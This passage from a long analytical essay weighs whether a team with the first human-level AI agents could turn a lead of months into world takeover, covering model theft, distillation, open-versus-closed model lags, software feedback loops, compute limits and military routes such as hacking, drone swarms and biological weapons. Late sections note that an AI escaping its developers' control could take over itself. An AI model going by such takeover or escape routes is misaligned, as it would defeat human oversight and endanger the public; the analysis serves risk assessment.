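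Theft of the trained model could end the team's lead much faster than spying ended the American lead in nuclear weapons. A rival who copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model at once on suitable chips, whereas a rival who steals only the design must still train a system from it. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb, but Soviet engineers also had to produce plutonium.

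Rivals can also learn from a model without breaking in, by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The owner can make this harder by limiting what the model will answer. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research tasks, and an older Claude model answers them instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A rival who trained on those answers would be copying the older model. Anthropic built the blocks to prevent misuse, so any protection against copying is a side effect. A team could prevent distillation by giving outsiders no access to its human-level agents.

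Secrecy can't prevent other teams from making the same discovery independently. Wu argues that researchers around the world share the scientific knowledge behind a breakthrough, so others may reach it soon afterwards. If the method is simple, many small teams could be close to it, some of them also working in secret. Other teams will take longer if the step needs several new ideas or a very large training run, or if they don't know which line of research to follow.

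Even a rival who learns about a better approach needs time to adopt it, and Bostrom expected this delay to help the leader. Wu accepts that switching could take as long as starting from scratch, since the rival may need new equipment and a different design. But rivals already close to human level with their own approach don't have to switch.

### Months and doublings

The value of a lead depends on the doubling time, as the earlier example of a seven-day lead showed, and on what is doubling. If the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year, it grows by about 1 per cent in four months, so a lead of that length gains a team very little. If the economy doubles every year, it grows by 26 per cent in four months. If it doubles every month, it grows by a factor of sixteen in the same time.

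A lead is much larger when measured in doublings of AI capability than in doublings of the economy. The 80 per cent time horizon doubles about every 4.2 months, so a four-month lead today is nearly one doubling on that measure, but little more than a hundredth of a doubling of world output. The capability measure is the better guide to a race between laboratories, while the economic measure is more useful for judging how far a leader could outgrow everyone else in factories and weapons.

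Either doubling time could change. Wu suggests that the leader might hit diminishing returns and slow down while its competitors are still advancing quickly. The same four-month lead would then give it a smaller and smaller advantage.

### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo's 2019 case for a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff relies on converting slow growth into fast growth in this way. He starts with war between industrial states and applies the chess rating system, in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about 90 per cent of the time. By his estimate, Germany in 1939 would have had roughly that advantage over the entire world of 1910. He isn't a historian, but he is fairly confident that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier.

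His main evidence comes from naval history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete about a decade later. By "obsolete" he means roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones combined. He thinks the same is true of aircraft, since planes fighting others thirty years older would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry. He also cites the colonial empires, in which small, technologically advanced nations repeatedly beat much larger ones.

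From these cases he infers that a lead of about thirty years would have been enough for a great power to take over the world. If AI makes change 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years.

The answer depends heavily on where in that range the speed falls. A four-month lead equals thirty years of industrial progress only if change is 90 times as fast. In Kokotajlo's story, the leading project starts a year ahead and its lead later narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial speed, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so his figures imply that the speed has roughly tripled by then. If it hasn't, a six-month lead equals well under thirty years of industrial progress over much of his range.

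The most obvious objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that no industrial power ever got thirty years ahead of the others. He accepts that there were always at least a few leading nations and that they kept one another in check. He thinks any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted. As he recalls, England passed laws to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise.

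He replies that a whole economy leaks far more information than an AI project does. He also expects leaks and spying to speed up far less than research, because the people and institutions involved will be much the same as today. A project that can keep a secret for a year today could still keep one for nearly that long after research speeds up, and far more research would get done in that time.

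This reply works for gossip, job changes and spying, but not for independent discovery. Rivals rediscover a result by doing research, so faster research would also speed up rediscovery. A result that takes a rival three years to find at today's speed would take eleven days at 100 times that speed. The leader would be ahead by the same number of doublings, but would have far less calendar time to build anything. Rediscovery would speed up less in the chimp-level scenario, because the rivals would have weaker agents.

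The historical comparisons also leave out the time needed to turn knowledge into power. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910 with its army and factories, but a laboratory that is ahead in AI research has neither. Wu gives the example of nuclear fission. German chemists discovered it in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945. During such a delay, other groups can make the same breakthrough. Wu adds that they need only find a way to resist the leader, which usually takes less time than learning to dominate everyone else.

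Bostrom also expected the lag between AI projects to resemble the gaps between twentieth-century nuclear or rocket programmes, which ranged from a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. But the United States launched its first satellite less than four months after Sputnik, because American engineers were already building their own rockets when Sputnik flew. How long a lead lasts depends as much on how far the second team has already come as on how well the first protects its work. Bostrom thought a gap of a few months would probably decide the outcome if takeoff lasted days or weeks, but would leave room for several projects if it lasted decades.

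### Lags between released models

AI developers have now released enough models for researchers to measure such gaps directly. Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An earlier analysis found an average gap of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

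Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking each day's best open-weight model and finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, or six to seven months of progress, since the best score has been rising by about 14 to 16 points a year. This is closer to the result of the stricter method.

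In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

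More recent measurements are near the top of AISI's range. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, by then the leading open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind (*Open-weight models*). In September it found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, which has little to do with hacking.

The team's lead ends as soon as one other laboratory catches up, so turnover at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index is more relevant than these figures, which describe how long the general public waits for a capability. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven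 weeks. By Kokotajlo's conversion, seven weeks would equal thirty years of the Industrial Revolution only if change were more than 200 times as fast as it was then.

A model can lose the top spot to a newer model from the same company, so its stay there can be shorter than the company's lead over its rivals. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook its GPT-5.4 Pro. Some changes at the top are also too small to mean much. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 outscored Google's Gemini 3 Pro by about 0.3 points, although the uncertainty in each score was several points. The seven-week figure therefore shows that several companies were close enough to keep changing places, but not that every leader lost a real advantage within seven weeks.

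### Two months or eight

A follower can match the leader on well-known tests and still be far behind on other work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some non-public ones. On those tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

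| Share of tasks solved | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming tasks) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (non-public programming tasks) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (non-public reasoning puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on the two public tests but more than thirty points behind on the two non-public ones. When CAISI combined all its tests on one scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times as high as DeepSeek's.

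Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public tests. Older tests also become too easy to separate the best models, because systems released far apart in time can all score close to 100 per cent. This weakens the argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) that AI leads don't last, which is based on a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The gap may have narrowed because Chinese developers were catching up, or partly because the tests had too few difficult questions to separate the two countries' models.

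AISI's results suggest a similar problem with short tests. GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months on short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated attack, and human-level agents would have to do long projects by themselves. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because there were fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

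The time it takes to match an older model is also a poor guide to how long the current leader will stay ahead. In June GLM-5.2 matched models released in February on AISI's short tasks. By then Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that the four-month lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat them. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which The Decoder describes as stronger than GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it still performed significantly below the newest leading models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain the gap. That would make sense if Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of a model that refused the most dangerous requests, but the test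 results alone can't confirm this explanation.

### Models that outsiders can't use

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap, because leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

Some companies release a model but restrict part of what it can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. This keeps dangerous skills away from most users, but it does little to preserve a lead in AI research, because the safeguards don't cover ordinary programming and rivals can pay to use Fable for that.

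A company widens the gap more directly when it keeps models to itself. A few days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR reported on AI research within the company. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's estimate concerned an internal system called Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. METR itself tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released version. Anthropic's researchers therefore had a newer model than outsiders could buy, although Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability.

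How much the leader's unreleased models add to its lead depends on how long followers hold back their own. Suppose the leader holds each model for three months before release and a follower holds each for one month. If the follower releases its model four months after the leader, the true lead is six months, because the follower held its model for two months less. If both hold their models for three months, the true lead is four months, the same as the gap between releases. Holding models back therefore adds more to the leader's lead over developers who release quickly, as many open-weight developers do, than to its lead over another secretive laboratory.

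The measured lags also come from an industry where leaders show rivals what is possible. An open-weight model took more than a year to reproduce GPT-4's abilities, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed four months later with R1, the first really capable open reasoning model. By then DeepSeek's engineers knew that such a model could work and what its answers looked like. A team that kept its human-level agents entirely to itself would give rivals no such help, so its lead could last longer than these lags suggest.

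But its rivals might be just as secretive. Wu points out that a leader may not even know some of its competitors exist. The team would then have to decide how to use its agents without knowing whether the next team was a week or a year behind.

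## What human-level agents could add during the lead

The fifth premise is that the team's agents become much more capable before a rival reaches human level. The team can make many more copies of its agents within hours, but making each one better takes research, which may need more computers than the team has.

### From one agent to 58,000

The hardware that trained a human-level agent can run many copies of it afterwards. For a rough estimate, suppose the training run took 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The hardware then performed about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each agent needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same hardware can run about 58,000 agents at once.

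The size of the training run is extrapolated from GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Two years of fivefold growth from GPT-4 gives 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Little is public about training runs since 2024, but if the trend has continued, the largest runs of 2026 are several times bigger than that.

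The figure for each agent is a guess based on the human brain. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts human learning at about 10²⁴ operations, which is roughly 10¹⁵ a second over thirty years. Nobody knows whether a human-level agent would need as much. If each agent needed ten times as much, the team could run 5,800 agents instead of 58,000, and if each needed a tenth, it could run 580,000. Making the training run ten times larger or smaller, over the same 100 days, would also raise or lower the count tenfold. If both inputs were off by a factor of ten and the errors compounded, the team could have as few as 580 agents or as many as 5.8 million.

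The middle figure is close to current practice. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Those agents still work with people or under their supervision, which the team's agents would not need to do.

A rival with the same hardware can run as many agents, or more if its agents are smaller, but they are only chimp-level. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a formula for how far running more copies can make up for lower ability. On the estimates they cite, which they consider out of date, one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about as much as 16 to 35 per cent more copies. At the index's recent rate of growth, a rival four months behind is about five points lower and would need two to four and a half times as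 many copies to match the team, which a rich rival could afford.

But the formula assumes that more copies can always replace better agents, which probably isn't true of long projects. In the earlier example of a 100-step project, a rival with the less reliable agents would need about sixty times as many attempts for each success, and a way to tell which attempts had succeeded.

### Research that speeds up research

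Copying gives a one-time increase in the number of agents, limited by the hardware, but the software feedback loop could keep making the agents more capable. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software quality means how much research the agents can do on the same hardware. If *r* is 2, doubling total research makes the software four times as good.

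Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays the same. To double software quality, the team must multiply its total research by 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling starts from this larger total, so it needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last. But the agents do research twice as fast after each doubling, so each one takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before. If *r* = 2, this factor is 0.71 and progress accelerates. If *r* = 0.7, it is 1.35 and progress slows down. At *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

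With *r* = 2, a four-month lead has time for only one doubling if the first doubling takes four months. But if the first takes one month, the second takes 0.71 months, the third takes half a month, and the whole infinite series takes about 3.4 months, which is shorter than the lead.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings in four months if the first takes four months | If it takes two months | If it takes one month |
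|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 2.5 | No limit |

Software can't improve without limit, so the last entry means only that the team would reach whatever limit exists before its rival arrived. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, usually bends into an S-shaped curve in finite natural systems long before it reaches infinity. Nobody knows where that bend would come for AI research.

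The other entries represent smaller gains than they seem to. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is three to four months of progress at the recent rate. Nearly three doublings would equal about ten months of ordinary progress, and five doublings about eighteen. A team that far ahead would have much better products than its rivals, but it would not obviously be able to dominate them. However, this conversion is based on models below human level, and the same number of points might matter more above it.

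The table also shows that the length of the first doubling matters at least as much as *r*. A team with *r* = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month gains more than a team with *r* = 2 and a first doubling of two months. Past progress gives some idea of how much the agents would have to speed up research. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. They attribute a factor of 1.5 to better hardware, 2.5 to higher spending and 3 to better algorithms. The software loop speeds up only the progress in algorithms. At a threefold gain each year, their efficiency has doubled about every seven and a half months. Research would have to go nearly twice as fast for the first doubling to take four months, and seven or eight times as fast for it to take one month. The threefold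 gain comes from the whole field, so a team that had to make all the progress by itself would need an even larger speed-up.

The model leaves out the time it takes to train a new system. Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, so a four-month lead has room for only one new generation. The team could improve its existing agents faster by fine-tuning them or giving them better tools. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that selected improvements of this kind are equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute, or between two and five doublings. Gains that large would help a great deal during a short lead, but the team's agents would start with the improvements developers already know about, so only new ones would count.

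The model also assumes that better software always means more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that this assumption combines. Better software can let the same hardware do more of the tasks agents can already do, or it can reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If research needs every kind of task, efficiency gains soon stop helping unless that share also shrinks. A team with truly human-level agents has few tasks left that only people can do. Its rivals have many more, so making their chimp-level agents more efficient would help them less.

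### Estimates of *r*

Economists estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought reports that Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI range from 0.8 to 3.5. Davidson and Houlden estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting for progress that efficiency alone doesn't capture. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues from evidence of this kind that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI handles the whole cycle of research, from choosing questions to testing new systems.

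Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* at about 1, the line between speeding up and slowing down. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been tripling each year, so each doubling of effort has come with a doubling of efficiency. The result depends heavily on which kinds of software progress the efficiency measure includes. The estimates they list range from 1.5-fold a year, for the early stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year for all methods together. With research effort still tripling, those figures would make *r* about 0.4 and 2.1.

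Past data may also mislead because laboratories hired researchers and bought computers at the same time. Human-level agents would give the team far more researchers but no more computers. Davidson and Houlden try to allow for this by counting only the intellectual work in their estimate, but nobody has observed a laboratory whose research staff grew a thousandfold while its hardware stayed the same.

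### Experiments need computers

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and these experiments use far more computing power than the final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. The team would therefore have more chips than its last training run used, but it would need most of them for experiments and couldn't run agents on them at the same time.

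How much this matters depends on how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more of one input makes up fairly well for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Suppose both inputs count equally at the start, and the team then gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more computers for experiments. In the standard formula, research output rises about thirtyfold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it not quite doubles, and it would never fully double however many more researchers the team added.

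Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Using a basic model, they found that computing power and research labour are substitutes. Using a second model, which allowed for the growing size of the leading AI systems, they found that the two are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. The results differ because experiments on small AI systems may not show what will work on large ones, so the same computers allow fewer useful experiments as the leading systems grow. Most of the uncertainty about the fifth premise could come from not knowing this elasticity, and the available data do not settle its value.

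Better software also lets each experiment use less computing power, and able researchers waste fewer experiments. If half of a laboratory's experiments are badly chosen, agents with excellent judgement could double what it learns from the same machines. But this gain has a limit, because even a perfect researcher must run some experiments to find out how a new design behaves.

Computing power could also limit how much a team gains from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains in efficiency came from innovations that help more at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of training computation and algorithm quality. With 100 units of training computation, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Beyond that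 point, even excellent methods invented by the team's agents would add nothing until the team had more computing power.

Buying enough computers during the lead would be difficult. The world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, so a team whose hardware grew at the same rate would have only about 50% more after four months. Suddenly trying to buy much more would also give rivals a reason to ask why.

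A burst of progress can end even when computers are plentiful, because AI may be able to improve some parts of its own training but not others. If two steps each account for half the cost of building a model, and agents make one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt". They expect the fastest gains in work that is easy to check, such as making existing models run more efficiently, and slower gains in designing new architectures.

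### Software, chips and factories

If software alone can't sustain the acceleration, AI could still speed up its own development by improving the supply of hardware. Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of that supply AI has to improve. Each kind includes everything in the row above it.

| Kind of explosion | What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would hold power |
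|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and ways of using models | Months, to train new models | About 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States and possibly a single company |
| AI-technology | Chip designs as well | Many months, to produce the new chips | About 75% | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip-industry firms in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
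| Full-stack | Chip production as well, with robots building the factories | Years, to build factories | About 90% | Many countries and industries, perhaps including China and the Gulf states |

Only a software explosion is likely to happen within a lead of a few months. The other kinds of explosion take longer and involve more companies and countries, which could slow the team down, charge it more or supply its competitors. The factors that make an explosion more likely therefore also reduce the chance that one team would control it.

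Forethought describes its percentages as very rough. They apply after AI has taken over the relevant work, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and conflict. They also cover any acceleration in progress, including one too slow to matter during a short lead. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes only 11 per cent less time than the last, so if the first takes four months, the second takes about three and a half and ends after the lead is over.

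An explosion could also be short. Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that software might improve by about twelve factors of ten before it reaches physical limits. In one scenario it finds fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion stops after three factors of ten. Forethought equates that to about one jump the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4. Based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it is about 45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or three years of progress at the recent rate. A team that gained three years in a few months would have a very large advantage, but further progress would then have to wait for new chips.

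Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably double about once a day eventually. It presents this rate as a theoretical limit that AI might approach after a long acceleration, so the rate is a poor guide to the first weeks after AI reaches human level.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI already does a large part of the work at the companies that build it. Anthropic's index measures how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the company says that Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, the share of work at this level rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher, with Claude at least doing large parts of tasks under close direction.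 None of the measured work was at AL5, the level assumed for all of the work in the feedback model.

Anthropic compiled these figures itself from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have. Until they check the index, it is better evidence of a rapid change within the company than of the exact share.

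Anthropic's research has sped up much less than the index might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in an August risk assessment, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This judgement is also self-reported, though a company eager to impress investors would have little reason to understate the speedup.

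Other measures of output have risen much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the lines of code merged per engineer each day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Checking the code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing code took half of all research time and became eight times as fast, research as a whole would be only 1.8 times as fast. Human-level agents could remove the checking bottleneck by reviewing one another's work, if they were reliable enough for the team to trust them.

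Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep progress speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power. For this to happen with *r* at 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must at least double research productivity. A doubling adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point has to raise productivity by about 15 per cent.

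They estimate that the actual gain is about 9 per cent, based on a survey of Anthropic staff, who reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive over a period when the company's best models gained 16 points. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by a little under half. Each doubling would then take about 1.35 times as long as the one before, the same as for a fully automated laboratory with *r* = 0.7.

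The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. If productivity had doubled instead, the gain would be about 4 per cent a point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine points, the gain per point would have just passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

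OpenAI reported a similar shift towards AI research in July, saying that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that the company considers the agents worth a growing part of its hardware, but we can't tell how large that part is without knowing the starting share.

### Good engineers and poor researchers

AI agents look close to replacing researchers when judged by tests with a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, though the models still fail at most complex debugging. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while the company's 2025 models had been level with its researchers.

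Agents do much worse when they have to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded Claude's papers as they would for a leading conference and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

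The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault they met, although nine of eleven researchers surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. They also proposed hypotheses much like those the authors had started with, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of the money for running the model unspent.

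The agents got good advice from copies of the model acting as reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats to weak findings when they should have started again. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers may have been biased because they knew that AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents' own negative reviews make unfair grading a less likely explanation for the rejections. It is also unclear how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving scores on clear measures of performance, agents that can already do the engineering might drive the feedback loop without much scientific taste.

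These results can support the fifth premise as well as weaken it. Present agents could not run the software loop alone, and giving a laboratory 58,000 of them would mostly produce more work for its people to judge. But if judgement is the main thing missing, the first team to supply it would have agents that could already do nearly everything else. Kirgis and colleagues suggest this could happen quickly if AI reviewers that reliably recognise good research provided the reward signal for training agents to do it. Since both papers deserved rejection, we can't tell from the experiment whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected anything.

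A team might also get a large gain in AI research without a similar gain elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills than in broad ones in the near term, because agents can practise programming and mathematics on problems whose answers a computer can check. Commanding an army, running a factory and winning an official's trust give slower and less certain feedback. Agents that good at AI research might make a breakthrough in learning from very little experience, which could extend the gains to such work. If they didn't make it before the lead ended, the team would have the best AI researchers in the world but only modestly better agents for everything else.

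## Whether the lead would be enough to take over

The sixth premise is that the team's agents become capable enough to defeat a world armed with intermediate systems. A research lead alone doesn't give the team this power. The team would also need money, computers that nobody can switch off, weapons or cyber tools that work against opponents who fight back, factories to make its equipment, and people or machines that obey it.

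The team would probably gain money first. If each of the 58,000 agents in the earlier estimate earned $250,000 a year, roughly what a software engineer costs, the team would take in about $4.8 billion during a four-month lead, enough to transform a laboratory of 200 people. But agents working for customers wouldn't be doing research, and a sudden flood of excellent work from a small company would make its rivals curious. The team could also buy only what others were willing to sell, and suppliers might take months or years to deliver chips or drones.

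Building factories and getting people to obey would take longer. A design for a better drone has no military value until somebody builds thousands of them. Soldiers, police officers and power-station engineers follow orders because they accept the authority of whoever is in charge or fear the consequences of refusing. A laboratory has no such authority, so it would have to persuade, pay or threaten people until it had enough robots to do without them.

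### A lead of months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence could greatly shorten this path. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a 20 to 30 year lead in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least matched the American-led coalition in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

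Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If progress were ten times faster, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years at the old pace. This fits his estimate that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's in the Gulf War. But a four-month lead would equal only a little over three years, and the Gulf War is not evidence that three years would be enough.

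His claim that "mere months" could be decisive therefore depends instead on AI improving so rapidly that a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He suggests that the first superhuman systems might be enough to take over even before they were widely deployed, because they could shut down opposing militaries by hacking, threaten leaders with small drone swarms or help to develop new biological weapons. This route needs few factories but a very large gain in ability. By the earlier estimates, a four-month lead would mostly be worth between four and eighteen months of ordinary progress, which is not obviously enough.

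RAND's Jim Mitre (2025) warned a US Senate subcommittee of a similar possibility in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He said AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not strike back by the same means. He also asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of people.

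In the same testimony, Mitre noted that adopting a new military technology has historically mattered more than inventing it first. Armies and large governments are much better at adoption than a laboratory of 200 people, because they already have the troops, bases and budgets. Adoption would matter less if the first attack with a new weapon succeeded completely, since the victim could not adopt anything afterwards. The argument that a lead of months would be enough therefore depends on whether one attack could end the contest.

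### Rivals one step behind

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that by the time one country has much better AI, its rivals will have improved too. Claims about decisive weapons often overlook this and compare future AI with today's armies and software. The paper gives the example of numbered levels of AI, where a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not a rival at level 29. It also cites the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. If so, slow progress in robotics would limit how much power even a very capable AI could provide in the short term.

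A defender of the takeover argument can reply that the levels need not be equally far apart. On the first premise, the step from chimp level to human level is unusually large, so a rival one design behind could be far behind in ability. The team might also climb several levels before its rival climbed one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion could open such a gap, but answer that it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, leaving no human group with the advantage. That is a good answer to the view they are criticising, that a government could gain from racing. It doesn't rule out the scenario here, because an AI that escaped the team's control could itself take over.

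The gap between the agents would also matter less for some kinds of defence than for others. A chimp-level agent can't invent a countermeasure alone, but it can watch for unusual purchases, search satellite images and speed up the work of human engineers. If the team needed a year to build a large number of drones, its opponents would have much of that year to respond once they noticed. A biological weapon could give far less warning because it requires less equipment. Defence would then depend on disease monitoring, protective equipment and vaccine factories that governments had prepared in advance. An epidemic could kill enormous numbers of people without making the survivors obey anyone. It would also endanger the team's own staff and suppliers, although that danger would deter an AI less than it would deter people.

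### Defeating nuclear retaliation

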